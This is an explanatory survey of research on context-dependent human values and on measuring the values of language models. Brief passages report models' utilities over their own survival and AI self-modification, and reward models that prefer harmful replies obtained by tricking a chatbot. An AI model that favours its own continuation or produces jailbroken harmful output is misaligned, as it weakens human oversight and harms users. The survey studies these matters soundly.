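Signed scores must be converted before the divergence can be used. The savings reply's scores of +6, −4 and −2 add up to zero, so they can't be divided by their total. Replacing the negative scores with zero gives benevolence a share of 1, but makes opposition to hedonism look like neutrality. Adding 10 to every score before dividing keeps opposition distinct from neutrality and gives shares of 0.53, 0.20 and 0.27, but these depend on the choice of 10.

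Neither measure detects a difference in overall strength. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 have the same order as scores of 6, 3 and 3, and both sets become shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An emphatic reply can therefore match perfectly on both measures when the user wants a mild one. The average difference between the original scores, 2.67 points here, shows the mismatch, provided that the user's and the reply's scores are on the same scale.

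## Building the situation into the representation

Comparing vectors works only if they contain what the decision depends on, and sometimes they don't. Suppose a doctor has a test result that a patient hasn't heard, and the patient is so fragile that hearing it now would do serious damage. Suppose also that a lawyer discovers that a statement they made in court was false, and correcting it would lose the client's case. Both disclosures would be honest but would seriously harm the person the professional serves, so a scorer could reasonably give them the same vector, say +8 for honesty and −6 for benevolence.

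Professional rules treat the clinician and the lawyer differently. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), whose *CONTEXTADAPT* tests how language models apply values in different professions, point out that medical guidance allows an exception to full disclosure when the clinician judges that the disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer's duty of candour to the court comes before the duty to the client, so the lawyer must correct the false statement.

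Any rule $f$ that takes only the vector as input must give the same answer in both cases, because $v_1 = v_2$ implies $f(v_1) = f(v_2)$. If the doctor should wait and the lawyer should speak, the rule gets at least one case wrong, whatever its weights or thresholds.

One reply is that the vector was too short, and that splitting honesty into honesty towards the person served and honesty towards a court would separate the two cases. This is mathematically correct, because any rule that uses values $v$ and a situation $c$ is also a function of the longer list $(v, c)$, so a long enough vector can always represent the difference.

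Scoring each value separately for each situation makes the vector long. Nineteen values in four professions, with separate scores for ordinary and exceptional cases, make 152 numbers. VALUEFLOW used about 300,000 comparisons to build the scale for one value, so 152 scales would take about 46 million. The designers would also have to predict which distinctions will matter. Few people could say in a survey how much they value candour towards courts, so the longer vector would be less useful for comparing people. Most designs therefore keep a short list of values and bring in the situation separately, either to change how much weight each value gets or to change what it requires.

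### Weighting values by relevance

The simplest design changes only the weights. For each question, Poole and Jahanbakhsh calculate

$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

for every value $v$. Here $u_v$ is the person's centred score from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and $r_v$ is a relevance score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how far the question involves the value. The two values with the highest $s_v$ become the targets for steering. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stop at two because adding more steering vectors tended to weaken the effect of each one.

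Suppose someone asks whether to buy the watch or give the money to the charity, and later asks whether to accept a promotion that would take up their weekends.

| Value (illustrative scores) | Priority $u$ | Relevance, watch or charity | Product $s$ | Relevance, promotion | Product $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
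| Hedonism | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Achievement | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

For the question about the watch, the targets are benevolence and security, which seems sensible. For the promotion, they are security and benevolence, although benevolence is irrelevant there. Benevolence scores 0, so it ranks above hedonism, which is central to the question but scores −0.6. Zero is the person's average on a centred scale, so multiplying an irrelevant value's score by zero puts that value in the middle of the ranking when it should be removed from consideration.

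Partial relevance causes a similar error. A value with priority −1.0 and relevance 0.5 scores −0.5, so it ranks above a fully relevant value with priority −0.6, even though it is less relevant and less important to the person.

The paper leaves unclear whether the implementation prevents the first error. In the main text, the formula ranks all the values, and the only exception is a question with no relevant values, which gets no steering. But according to an appendix, the prompt selects from "scenario-relevant values", which implies that irrelevant values are removed before the ranking. Anyone who reuses the method may want to check the released code for this filter.

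A filter alone wouldn't fix the promotion example. Without benevolence, the targets would be security and hedonism, and the prompt would describe this person as strongly valuing hedonism, even though it matters little to them. The prompt also lists up to two other relevant values with negative scores as low priorities, which here would include achievement but not hedonism. A safer rule is to select only values with $r_v > 0$ and $u_v > 0$ as targets, even if this leaves one target or none.

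In this design, a language model reads each question and assigns the relevance scores. This takes one extra model call per question, and each user has to answer a 57-item questionnaire once. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that replies fitted users' profiles better with this selection than with the whole profile in the prompt. They acknowledge that the model gives everyone the same relevance scores, although people often disagree about which values a situation involves.

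A system can also select values by relevance alone. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 values against each input, using a model that judges whether one text implies another, and keeps the top six. Its replies are meant to represent a range of views, so it doesn't need one user's priorities. Relevance is therefore never multiplied by a negative priority, which could rank an irrelevant value above a relevant one. But the method normally keeps six values even when a question involves only two.

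Relevance scores still can't distinguish the doctor's case from the lawyer's. Honesty is fully relevant to both, so $r = 1$ in each, and the score doesn't represent what honesty requires in either case.

### Support and opposition in a particular situation

An earlier design, *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), represents a situation by the values, rights and duties that bear on it, and also records whether each one supports or opposes a given action. The patient's right to know opposes withholding the test result, while the duty to avoid harm supports it. In the court case, loyalty to the client supports staying silent and the duty of candour opposes it.

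The entries can differ between situations, so the duty of candour can appear in the lawyer's case without being in every other vector. People who checked the entries could also add any missing values.

Whoever describes the situation supplies the context, and a trained model predicts which values are relevant and whether each supports or opposes the action. Each new situation therefore needs a new prediction, which can only be as good as the description. If the person asking about the watch doesn't mention the debts, the model has no basis for listing a duty to repay them. Two situations may also share few values, which makes it harder to compare people or models across them.

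As with a value vector, someone still has to decide which entry prevails. In some professions, rules already settle whether candour outweighs loyalty.

### Tables of professional rules

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi collected such rules for medicine, law, finance and national security. They started with 45 candidate documents and kept the 24 that had usable provisions on honesty, autonomy or confidentiality. For each value in each profession, their table gives the default rule, the person or body the duty serves, and any exceptions with their conditions. The entries for honesty show how much the rules for one value can vary.

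| Profession | Default rule | Owed mainly to | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Tell the full truth, including about errors | The patient | Disclosure itself would cause serious harm, or the patient has asked not to know |
| Law | Never knowingly mislead; correct false statements | The court, then the client | No single exception; a lawyer who would otherwise assist a crime or fraud must first withdraw |
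| Finance | Give accurate information | Markets and trading partners as a whole | None specific to honesty |
| National security | Report truthfully | Ministers and oversight bodies | None in the documents |

To apply the table, a program identifies the profession and the value, starts from the default rule and checks the conditions for an exception. The doctor can withhold the result only if hearing it, and not the illness, would cause the harm. The doctor must also consult a colleague, document the benefits and harms, and plan to tell the patient once they can tolerate the news. No exception covers the lawyer's situation, so the lawyer follows the default rule and corrects the statement.

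The entries for confidentiality show that exceptions can depend on different kinds of fact. A doctor may break confidentiality to prevent sufficiently serious harm, so a severity score with a threshold could represent that rule. In national security, the exception for reporting wrongdoing depends on whether the conduct is criminal or unlawful, however much harm it does, so the program needs a yes-or-no value. Law has both kinds of exception, one for preventing death or substantial injury and another for crimes or frauds that use the lawyer's services.

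One label can also cover two duties. In law, "autonomy" can mean the client's right to set the goals of a case or the lawyer's independence from pressure from the client. A single autonomy score would combine them even when they conflict, so Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi record them separately.

This design needs people to read the codes and keep the table up to date. For each case, a user or a model must identify the profession and the facts that bear on an exception. The sources are mostly British, American or international, and only three cover national security. No professional from the four fields independently validated the table. The twelve models tested mostly recommended actions that matched the table, but that doesn't show that the table is right.

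Most everyday questions aren't covered by a professional code. One would apply to the savings question if a financial adviser answered it, but not if a friend did.

### Values cards and the moral graph

Where no code exists, researchers can ask people what matters in a situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as the things a person pays attention to when making a choice, except those that are only means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second check reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

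A values card describes one value with a title, a short summary and a list of what a person who holds that value attends to. The word "honesty" can refer to values on several cards.

| Card | What the person attends to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | How strong the evidence is, and whether a claim is fact or speculation |
| Honest Exchange | How the listener might misunderstand, and whether they have a chance to give their view |
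| Embodied Authenticity | Whether the words feel true to oneself, even when they are hard to say |

A blunt, heartfelt guess could fit the Embodied Authenticity card but violate the Epistemic Humility card. So two people who hold different cards could disagree about whether a reply is honest, even if both rate honesty highly in a survey.

To produce the cards, a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews people about their choices. If someone answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects, or about a time when they or someone they admire lived by it. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

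The next step is to connect the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with further concerns. For the savings question, a card about giving generously might link to one about caring for everyone who bears the cost of a gift, in the context "when the giver owes money". The graph might not contain that link if the giver had no debts.

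GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one card to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the program adds a link between the cards for that context. The cards and links together form the moral graph.

To find the best card for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A card gets credit from the cards it improves on, and more credit if those cards rank highly themselves. Suppose people judge card A wiser than P and wiser than Q, and card D wiser than A. Give each card a base score of 1 and pass on 85% of a card's score along its link:

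$$P = Q = 1, \qquad A = 1 + 0.85\,(1 + 1) = 2.7, \qquad D = 1 + 0.85 \times 2.7 \approx 3.3.$$

Card D ranks first, although it beat only one card directly and A beat two. This makes sense if people who prefer A to P would also prefer D to P. The ranking also depends heavily on the link from A to D, because one mistaken judgment there would put the wrong card first.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process with 500 Americans, using three prompts: a request for advice about abortion, a question about a child who refuses to do homework, and a question about the weapons carried by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 links, including one small cycle whose links the team ignored when ranking the cards. Most participants (89%) thought their own card had ended up in a fair position.

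They also found some evidence, though only from one card on one question, that PageRank can move cards common among people with relevant experience towards the top. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

The wisdom judgments are harder to interpret because GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Some participants may have approved of a well-told story more than of the change it described. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the process. One way to measure this bias would be to write equally persuasive stories for each change and its reverse, then count how many people accept both.

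Another result bears on whether values need contexts. Participants saw cards from their own scenario and from the other two, and chose the ones that would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They picked both kinds almost equally often (38.2% and 38.3% of the times they saw them). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. But it could also mean that the situation made little difference to people's choices, which would weaken the case for attaching cards to contexts. These explanations can't be separated using this test, partly because the program had already selected cards similar in theme to each participant's own.

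Participants supply the values, and a language model writes the context labels. In a conversation, a model would have to describe the current context, match it to a label and retrieve the best card, repeating these steps as the conversation changes. The trial took a typical participant 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of model text per person, or about 17.5 million in all.

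Klingefjord and colleagues left open how to train a model on the graph and whether users would prefer the result. *Wise AI*, a funding proposal by Klingefjord, described fine-tuning an open model with synthetic data as the next step. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) later extended the programme from AI systems to institutions, using "thick models of value".

### Preference data with missing context

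Developers who train reward models on people's choices between replies may leave out context without noticing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be the rater's income, the instructions they followed or an assumption they made about the user.

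They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks the replies by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common, so an actual reward model will follow the rule only approximately.

Suppose raters compare three answers to the savings question, which doesn't mention debts. In 55% of comparisons, the rater imagines someone without debts and ranks giving away all the savings first, giving away half second and buying the watch third. In the other 45%, the rater imagines someone with debts and ranks giving away half first, buying the watch (which the person could resell) second and giving away all the savings third.

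| Reply | Beats "give it all away" | Beats "give half, save half" | Beats "buy the watch" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give it all away" | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| "Give half, save half" | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| "Buy the watch" | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

The reward model ranks giving half first, although a majority of raters prefer giving it all away. If the developer removes the watch from the data, giving it all away wins by 0.55 to 0.45. The order of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the developer included. If the model took the context as an input, it could instead learn one order for people with debts and another for people without.

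Borda counts also reward dishonest answers. If the raters who imagine no debts pretend to prefer the watch to giving half, the scores become 0.55 for giving it all away, 0.50 for the watch and 0.45 for giving half, so their favourite wins.

Comparisons don't record how much is at stake, either. Giving everything away might ruin someone with debts and only slightly please someone without them, but each comparison counts the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, and the few who need it lose a lot as a result. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each reply from comparisons alone.

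Hidden context can make the learned order of replies differ from the order of their average benefit when it favours some replies over others, as the debts do. If it only adds the same kind of independent random variation to every reply, as careless rating might, the two orders generally match.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect with real data. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful reply in half of the pairs and the less harmful reply in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. The combined model's training data did not indicate which standard the raters had used. They then compared safe replies with harmful ones that people had obtained by tricking a chatbot.

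| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, predicting a range of scores and using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In their partial remedy, shown in the last row, the model predicts a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that raters judged the reply by different standards. Choosing replies by the low end of the distribution penalises those that do badly by one of those standards. Nobody has to record the context, which saves work, but the model can detect only that some context is missing. For the savings question, it could show that raters disagree about giving everything away, but not that the disagreement is about debts.

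A developer who can identify the context can add it to the input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into two steps, choosing a context and then judging which reply is better in that context. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the reward $r(x, c, A)$ depends on the context $c$ as well as the prompt $x$ and the reply $A$.

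A system that identifies the right context 90% of the time and then judges correctly 90% of the time gets both steps right in only 81% of cases. Existing preference models improved when Pitis and colleagues gave them the context, but didn't take full account of it. A reward model they trained to judge preferences in context did better than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on the datasets they tested. The approach needs preference labels that specify a context, and once it is deployed, either the user has to state the context or a model has to infer it.

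### Values that the situation activates

The designs so far treat a person's priorities as fixed and change how they apply. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the situation change the priorities themselves, in order to simulate what particular people do. For example, someone who usually values self-direction highly may act mainly on hedonism after an exhausting day at work. The system's value vector therefore describes how active each of Schwartz's ten values is at a given moment.

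The system works in two stages. A language model fine-tuned on records of human behaviour proposes several actions, $a_1, \dots, a_N$. A separate model, the verifier, then scores how well each action fits the context $C$ and the values $V$, and the program selects

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_i} f(a_i, C, V),$$

the action with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier on human data because a language model that checks its own proposals may approve its own stereotypes.

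Agents that relied on prompts alone showed signs of such stereotyping. When these agents had to reason more about a person's psychology, the simulated people became more alike. With the most reasoning, the variance of the population's values was 41% lower than in the human data, whereas with the full system it was 1% higher.

The context comes from records such as a person's location, the time and their past behaviour, so the design needs a lot of data. The team used 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit, and tested the system on users whose records they had kept out of training.

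| System | Accuracy on review ratings | Accuracy on places visited |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without the verifier | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Full system | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from values. The full system uses a verifier to choose among several proposals, and a verifier given only the context might also choose well. Zhang and colleagues could test this by removing the values from the verifier's input or replacing them with another person's. If accuracy stayed the same, the value vector would be contributing little to the gain.

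Predicting behaviour is also different from giving advice. After a bad week, the person with the savings may well buy the watch and regret it the next day. A system that predicts the purchase has simulated the person correctly, but an adviser that recommends it may have served them badly. To train an adviser this way, a developer would need to know which choices people still endorsed later, and records of where they went or what they posted seldom include that.

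## Testing whether value measurements hold when the situation changes

A developer who measures a model's values with one set of questions usually wants to know how the model will behave in other situations. Whether the measurement still holds depends on what changes. For example, someone might ask a model the question about the watch and the charity, then score how strongly it recommends giving the money away.

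| What changes | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The two options swap places | Stay the same |
| Task or setting | The model answers in a newspaper column instead of a private chat | Disputed |
| Facts that alter what the value requires | The person has debts that their partner would have to repay | Move |

People disagree about the task because they disagree about whether a model has values of its own or mostly imitates the kind of text requested. A model with its own values should recommend much the same thing in a column as in a chat, while one that mostly imitates will change its recommendations with the genre.

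### The case for values that belong to the whole model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent.

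They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. The utility varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, the gap between the averages, measured against their combined spread, is

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}},$$

and the model prefers $x$ with probability $\Phi(d)$, which comes from the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ 76% of the time.

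These utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Preference cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The team also calculated exchange rates between goods. For each good, they fitted the utility curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, where $N is the quantity, and then found the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. On this measure, one Japanese life had about the same utility for OpenAI's GPT-4o as ten American lives.

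Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on the prompt. They translated the questions to cover seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and changed the option labels. They also put the questions after a long, unrelated software task. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

None of these changes gives the model a different job while it chooses. A model with coherent preferences in one setting could have different but equally coherent preferences in another. For example, it could rank all 500 outcomes without cycles as a private adviser, then rank them in a different order, also without cycles, as a columnist.

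### Choosing while writing something else

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with five models and more than 1.2 million choices. They varied the deployment context, meaning the task in which a model makes a choice. In a line before the question, they told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and in a line after the question, they told it to reason within that task. A neutral version contained only the question. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

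In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. For each of the 300 combinations of model, trait and pair of contexts, the team tested whether the model's choices differed between the two contexts. The difference was significant in 37% of the combinations, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased prompts and with different values of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

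| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Cells with a significant difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The result for temperature is about what chance would produce. Three cells are too few to estimate the rate for paraphrases precisely, but it is probably well below the rate for context. The comparison covers only one model, which the team picked because it was the most context-sensitive of the open models they tested.

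The number of significant cells depends on how consistently a model answers as well as on how far its preferences shift. If a model answers the same way on every repeat, even a small shift will be significant, while a larger shift can go undetected if the answers are erratic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 33 significant cells out of 60 and Llama 3.1 8B had 15, but Claude's preferences may not have moved twice as far as Llama's.

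Two of the traits, life expectancy and democracy, have published measures. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether a model is writing a school essay or a video script, yet 31% of the cells for these two traits showed a significant difference, compared with 40% for the four subjective traits. Some of the context effect therefore has little to do with values. But the size of the shifts suggests that values, or at least opinions, do play a part. The gap in average rank between Global North and Global South countries moved by 1.9 places across contexts on the subjective traits, but only 0.4 places on the other two. The shifts also went in the same direction for all five models, which favoured the Global South more when writing a video script and the Global North more in the neutral version.

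### A stable order with unstable exchange rates

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own survival. The outcomes kept broadly the same order when the context changed, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from two contexts.

Such a high correlation leaves room for a lot of local change. Divide 50 outcomes into ten consecutive blocks of five, and reverse the order inside every block. The squared changes in rank add up to 40 per block, or 400 in all, so

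$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 400}{50 \times (50^2 - 1)} \approx 0.98.$$

The order within every block is now reversed, but the correlation is still almost perfect because every outcome has stayed in its block. In the experiment, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. World events, which included nuclear war, were the most stable group, with significant changes in 7% of comparisons, versus 24% for human lives and 34% for animals. When the task was a school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other contexts.

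Exchange rates were less stable. The team calculated one for each pair of outcomes by dividing one utility by the other, with "no change" fixed at zero, and compared the results across the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two contexts, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

These are ratios of utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates, the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. The two measures can change by different amounts. Suppose the utility of $N$ units is $\ln N + 2$ for one good and $\ln N + 1$ for another. One unit of the first has twice the utility of one unit of the second, but it takes $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ units of the second to match it. If a new context raises the 2 to 2.5, the ratio of utilities grows by 25%, while the quantity needed grows by 65%, to about 4.5. The 2.47-fold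 shift therefore doesn't mean that a model would accept 2.47 times as many lives in a trade. Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which may explain the most extreme results, such as shifts of more than 150-fold for one pair in twenty in Mistral Small 4. The median is less affected.

On this evidence, a developer can measure a model's broad priorities in one context and expect them to hold in another, at least for tasks like these. Anyone who claims that a model values one thing ten times as much as another should specify the context in which they measured it.

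Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the choices change. A model writing a Reddit post may apply different priorities, or it may keep its priorities and predict what a Reddit user would say. The distinction matters for inferring from the posts how the model will act when nobody specifies a genre, but not for predicting what the posts will recommend.

### Changing the form of the question

Even when the setting stays the same, researchers can extract a model's answer in several ways. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh et al., 2025) compares three of them on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. The first uses the probability that the model's next token is an option label, such as "A". The second uses the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Very important". The third has the model write ten answers and counts how often it picks each option.

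All three methods gave noticeably different results when the team changed the style of the prompt, reversed the labels or replaced letters with numbers. Probabilities of whole answers changed the least, and larger models were steadier than small ones. Seemingly trivial details could have large effects. For example, some models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space before it, and counting one instead of the other could change the preferred answer to more than half the questions.

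This seems to contradict the strong correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found after changing the labels. But the models differ, and averaging over both orders removes some of the bias towards one position. A list of outcomes that runs from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact will also keep its broad order under almost any label, whereas a small bias can change an answer from "very important" to "rather important".

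Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model's survey answers predict its judgments about actions. In one scenario, a spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home, and the model rates two responses, preparing a room and looking for a nearby care facility. A model that rates family as very important in the survey should prefer preparing a room. In most cases, the correlation between survey answers and action ratings was only 0.1 to 0.3.

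A weak correlation can come from noisy measurement as well as from a weak connection between values and actions. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities, the shares of variance that don't come from error. With reliabilities of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The team averaged over prompt styles and option orders, which should reduce the noise, but anyone who reports such a correlation should report the reliabilities with it.

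Measured values can also depend on the length of the answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave small models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should reveal their health status publicly. For short answers, the models chose an action, and the team estimated which values best explained the choices. For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first, and the team measured how early each value appeared. The two sets of priorities correlated only weakly. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences modestly improved the agreement.

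These two measures differ in more than length. A model might choose honesty when forced to decide, but open a long answer with an argument about kindness because that is a gentler way to begin. Comparing long answers with each other isolates the effect of length better, since the task and the scoring stay the same. Priorities from lists of 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than they matched those from lists of five, so length itself seems to have some effect. Nair and Wang also cite earlier work in which models answered political questions differently in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The models in their own study all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the larger ones now in use may be more consistent.

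### When the rule stays the same and the stakes change

A test of proper sensitivity needs cases for which someone has already decided the right response. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote 107 such scenarios based on their table of professional rules and collected ten answers to each from 12 models. A panel of three judge models scored each recommended action 1 if it matched the table, 0.5 if it matched partly and 0 if it didn't.

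The average was 95.9%, but a model can pass many of the scenarios without adapting. In one, a patient asks a doctor whether a procedure will affect their ability to do a job they love. In the legal version, a client asks a solicitor about their chances at trial. Both call for a direct, candid answer, so a model that is candid with everyone passes both. Only 24 of the 107 scenarios test exceptions to the default rule. Models rarely made mistakes on these either, and when they did, they most often followed the default rule when an exception applied.

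The justifications varied far more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cited the correct professional rule in 76.9% of its answers, but Gemma 2 27B did so in only 25.6%. Across all the models, most other justifications appealed to a general principle, such as the importance of honesty. A model may not cite a rule it has learned, so a low share is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule. The shares also depend on the judge. The overall share was 50.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna as judge and 28.9% with Command A, although the judges ranked the models similarly. All three judges were also among the 12 models tested.

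A second experiment with 144 scenarios changed details that, according to the table, should make no difference. Naming the profession, or making the model an adviser instead of the decision-maker, changed the average score by about one point. Raising the stakes increased it by about ten points, from 83.4% to 93.7%, even though the team kept both versions on the same side of every threshold in the rules.

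| Model and duty | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, medical honesty | 8.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B, medical confidentiality | 92.5% | 30.0% |

Both models disclosed more when the consequences were serious. This raised the score when the duty was to tell the patient and lowered it when the duty was to keep a secret. Averaging over the two duties would have hidden most of the effect.

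How bad these failures are depends on whether the table is right. Some doctors might say that leaving out a trivial detail doesn't breach the duty of candour, in which case Llama's low score would partly reflect an overly strict table. No professional validated the table or the scenarios, and their advice would have been most useful in borderline cases like these.

Another large effect disappeared when the judge changed. On confidentiality towards national security institutions, the panel's scores rose from 9.9% at low stakes to 88.2% at high stakes. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the only judge, the same answers scored 75.6% and 75.0%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat this result as illustrative only. The ten-point average effect varied less, staying between 9.2 and 11.3 points under every judge.

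### Pressure, roles and conflicts

A model answering a questionnaire can approve of every value without having to choose between them. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire with their responses to conflicts between values opposed on Schwartz's circle. After centring, benevolence and tradition scored higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity scored lower for nine and universalism for eight. ConflictScope, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe, also constructs scenarios in which values compete directly.

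Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a move from ideals to pragmatic priorities. The scenarios may also explain part of the change, because they determine how much of each value is at stake. In one, a country plans a water project that would secure its regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream. If the damage were slight, support for universalism would probably be lower even if the model's priorities were the same.

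The team then gave the models roles. In a conflict over mass surveillance, for example, a model might argue as a security official or as a civil rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest when the role favoured it, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between when there was no role. This shows that models can argue for an assigned position, much as a barrister can defend one client and prosecute another without changing their values. The results with roles wouldn't tell a developer what the model recommends when it has no role.

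The effect of pressure is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues told the models that delay would cause systemic failure and that they had to choose one side. Security then rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. This may be the right response to a new fact, since an emergency is a good reason to put safety before pleasure. Testing that would require one prompt with the same time limit but no threatened disaster, and another with the same disaster but plenty of time to decide.

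*Do LLMs Have Values?* varied the situation more gradually, describing economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community or social hierarchy at five levels of intensity before each survey question. Ratings of power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, and those of universalism and benevolence changed least. Zhang and colleagues also found universalism stable, but benevolence less so. When they invited criticism of these two values, none of the ten models evaluated universalism negatively on average, while five evaluated benevolence negatively. Ratings of the two values may have changed little in the survey because models already rate them highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

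In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, step-by-step reasoning made models 10% to 14% less sensitive to economic, normative and hierarchical situations and 13% more sensitive to risk. Two evaluations of the same model can therefore give different results because the model reasoned first in only one of them.

### Comparing models with people in the same setting

If people's priorities change between settings, a model that matches them should change too. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 112 people in seven countries about 56 values in four settings: healthcare, education, collaborative writing and public services. It put the same questions to five models. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people most closely about which values to accept or reject, with an average F1 score of 0.529.

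That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many values people rejected. The team coded rejection as 1, the case that an F1 score normally tracks. If people rejected 36% of the values, a model that rejected everything would be right in 36% of its rejections and would find all of theirs, so its score would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.36 \times 1}{0.36 + 1} \approx 0.53.$$

For the same reason, India's low scores, between 0.235 and 0.345, might mean that models fit Indian respondents badly or that those respondents rejected fewer values. The main results also compare countries rather than the four settings, and only four people answered for each setting in each country. *ValueCompass* offers a way to test whether models and people shift together across settings, but its published scores don't show whether they do.

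### What would tell the explanations apart

When a score changes with the situation, the model's values may be unstable, the instrument may be poor, or the model may be responding properly to a relevant change. Researchers can test these explanations against each other by also recording what the model does in a separate task, because each implies different results.

| Test | Unstable values | Poor instrument | Proper sensitivity |
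|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Score may hold | Score changes | Score holds |
| Measure the value in two ways in each setting | Both measures shift together | The measures shift separately | Both measures shift together |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Actions change | Score changes, actions don't | Neither changes |
| Change a fact that alters what the value requires | Actions change in no consistent direction | Score doesn't follow actions | Actions change as the value requires |

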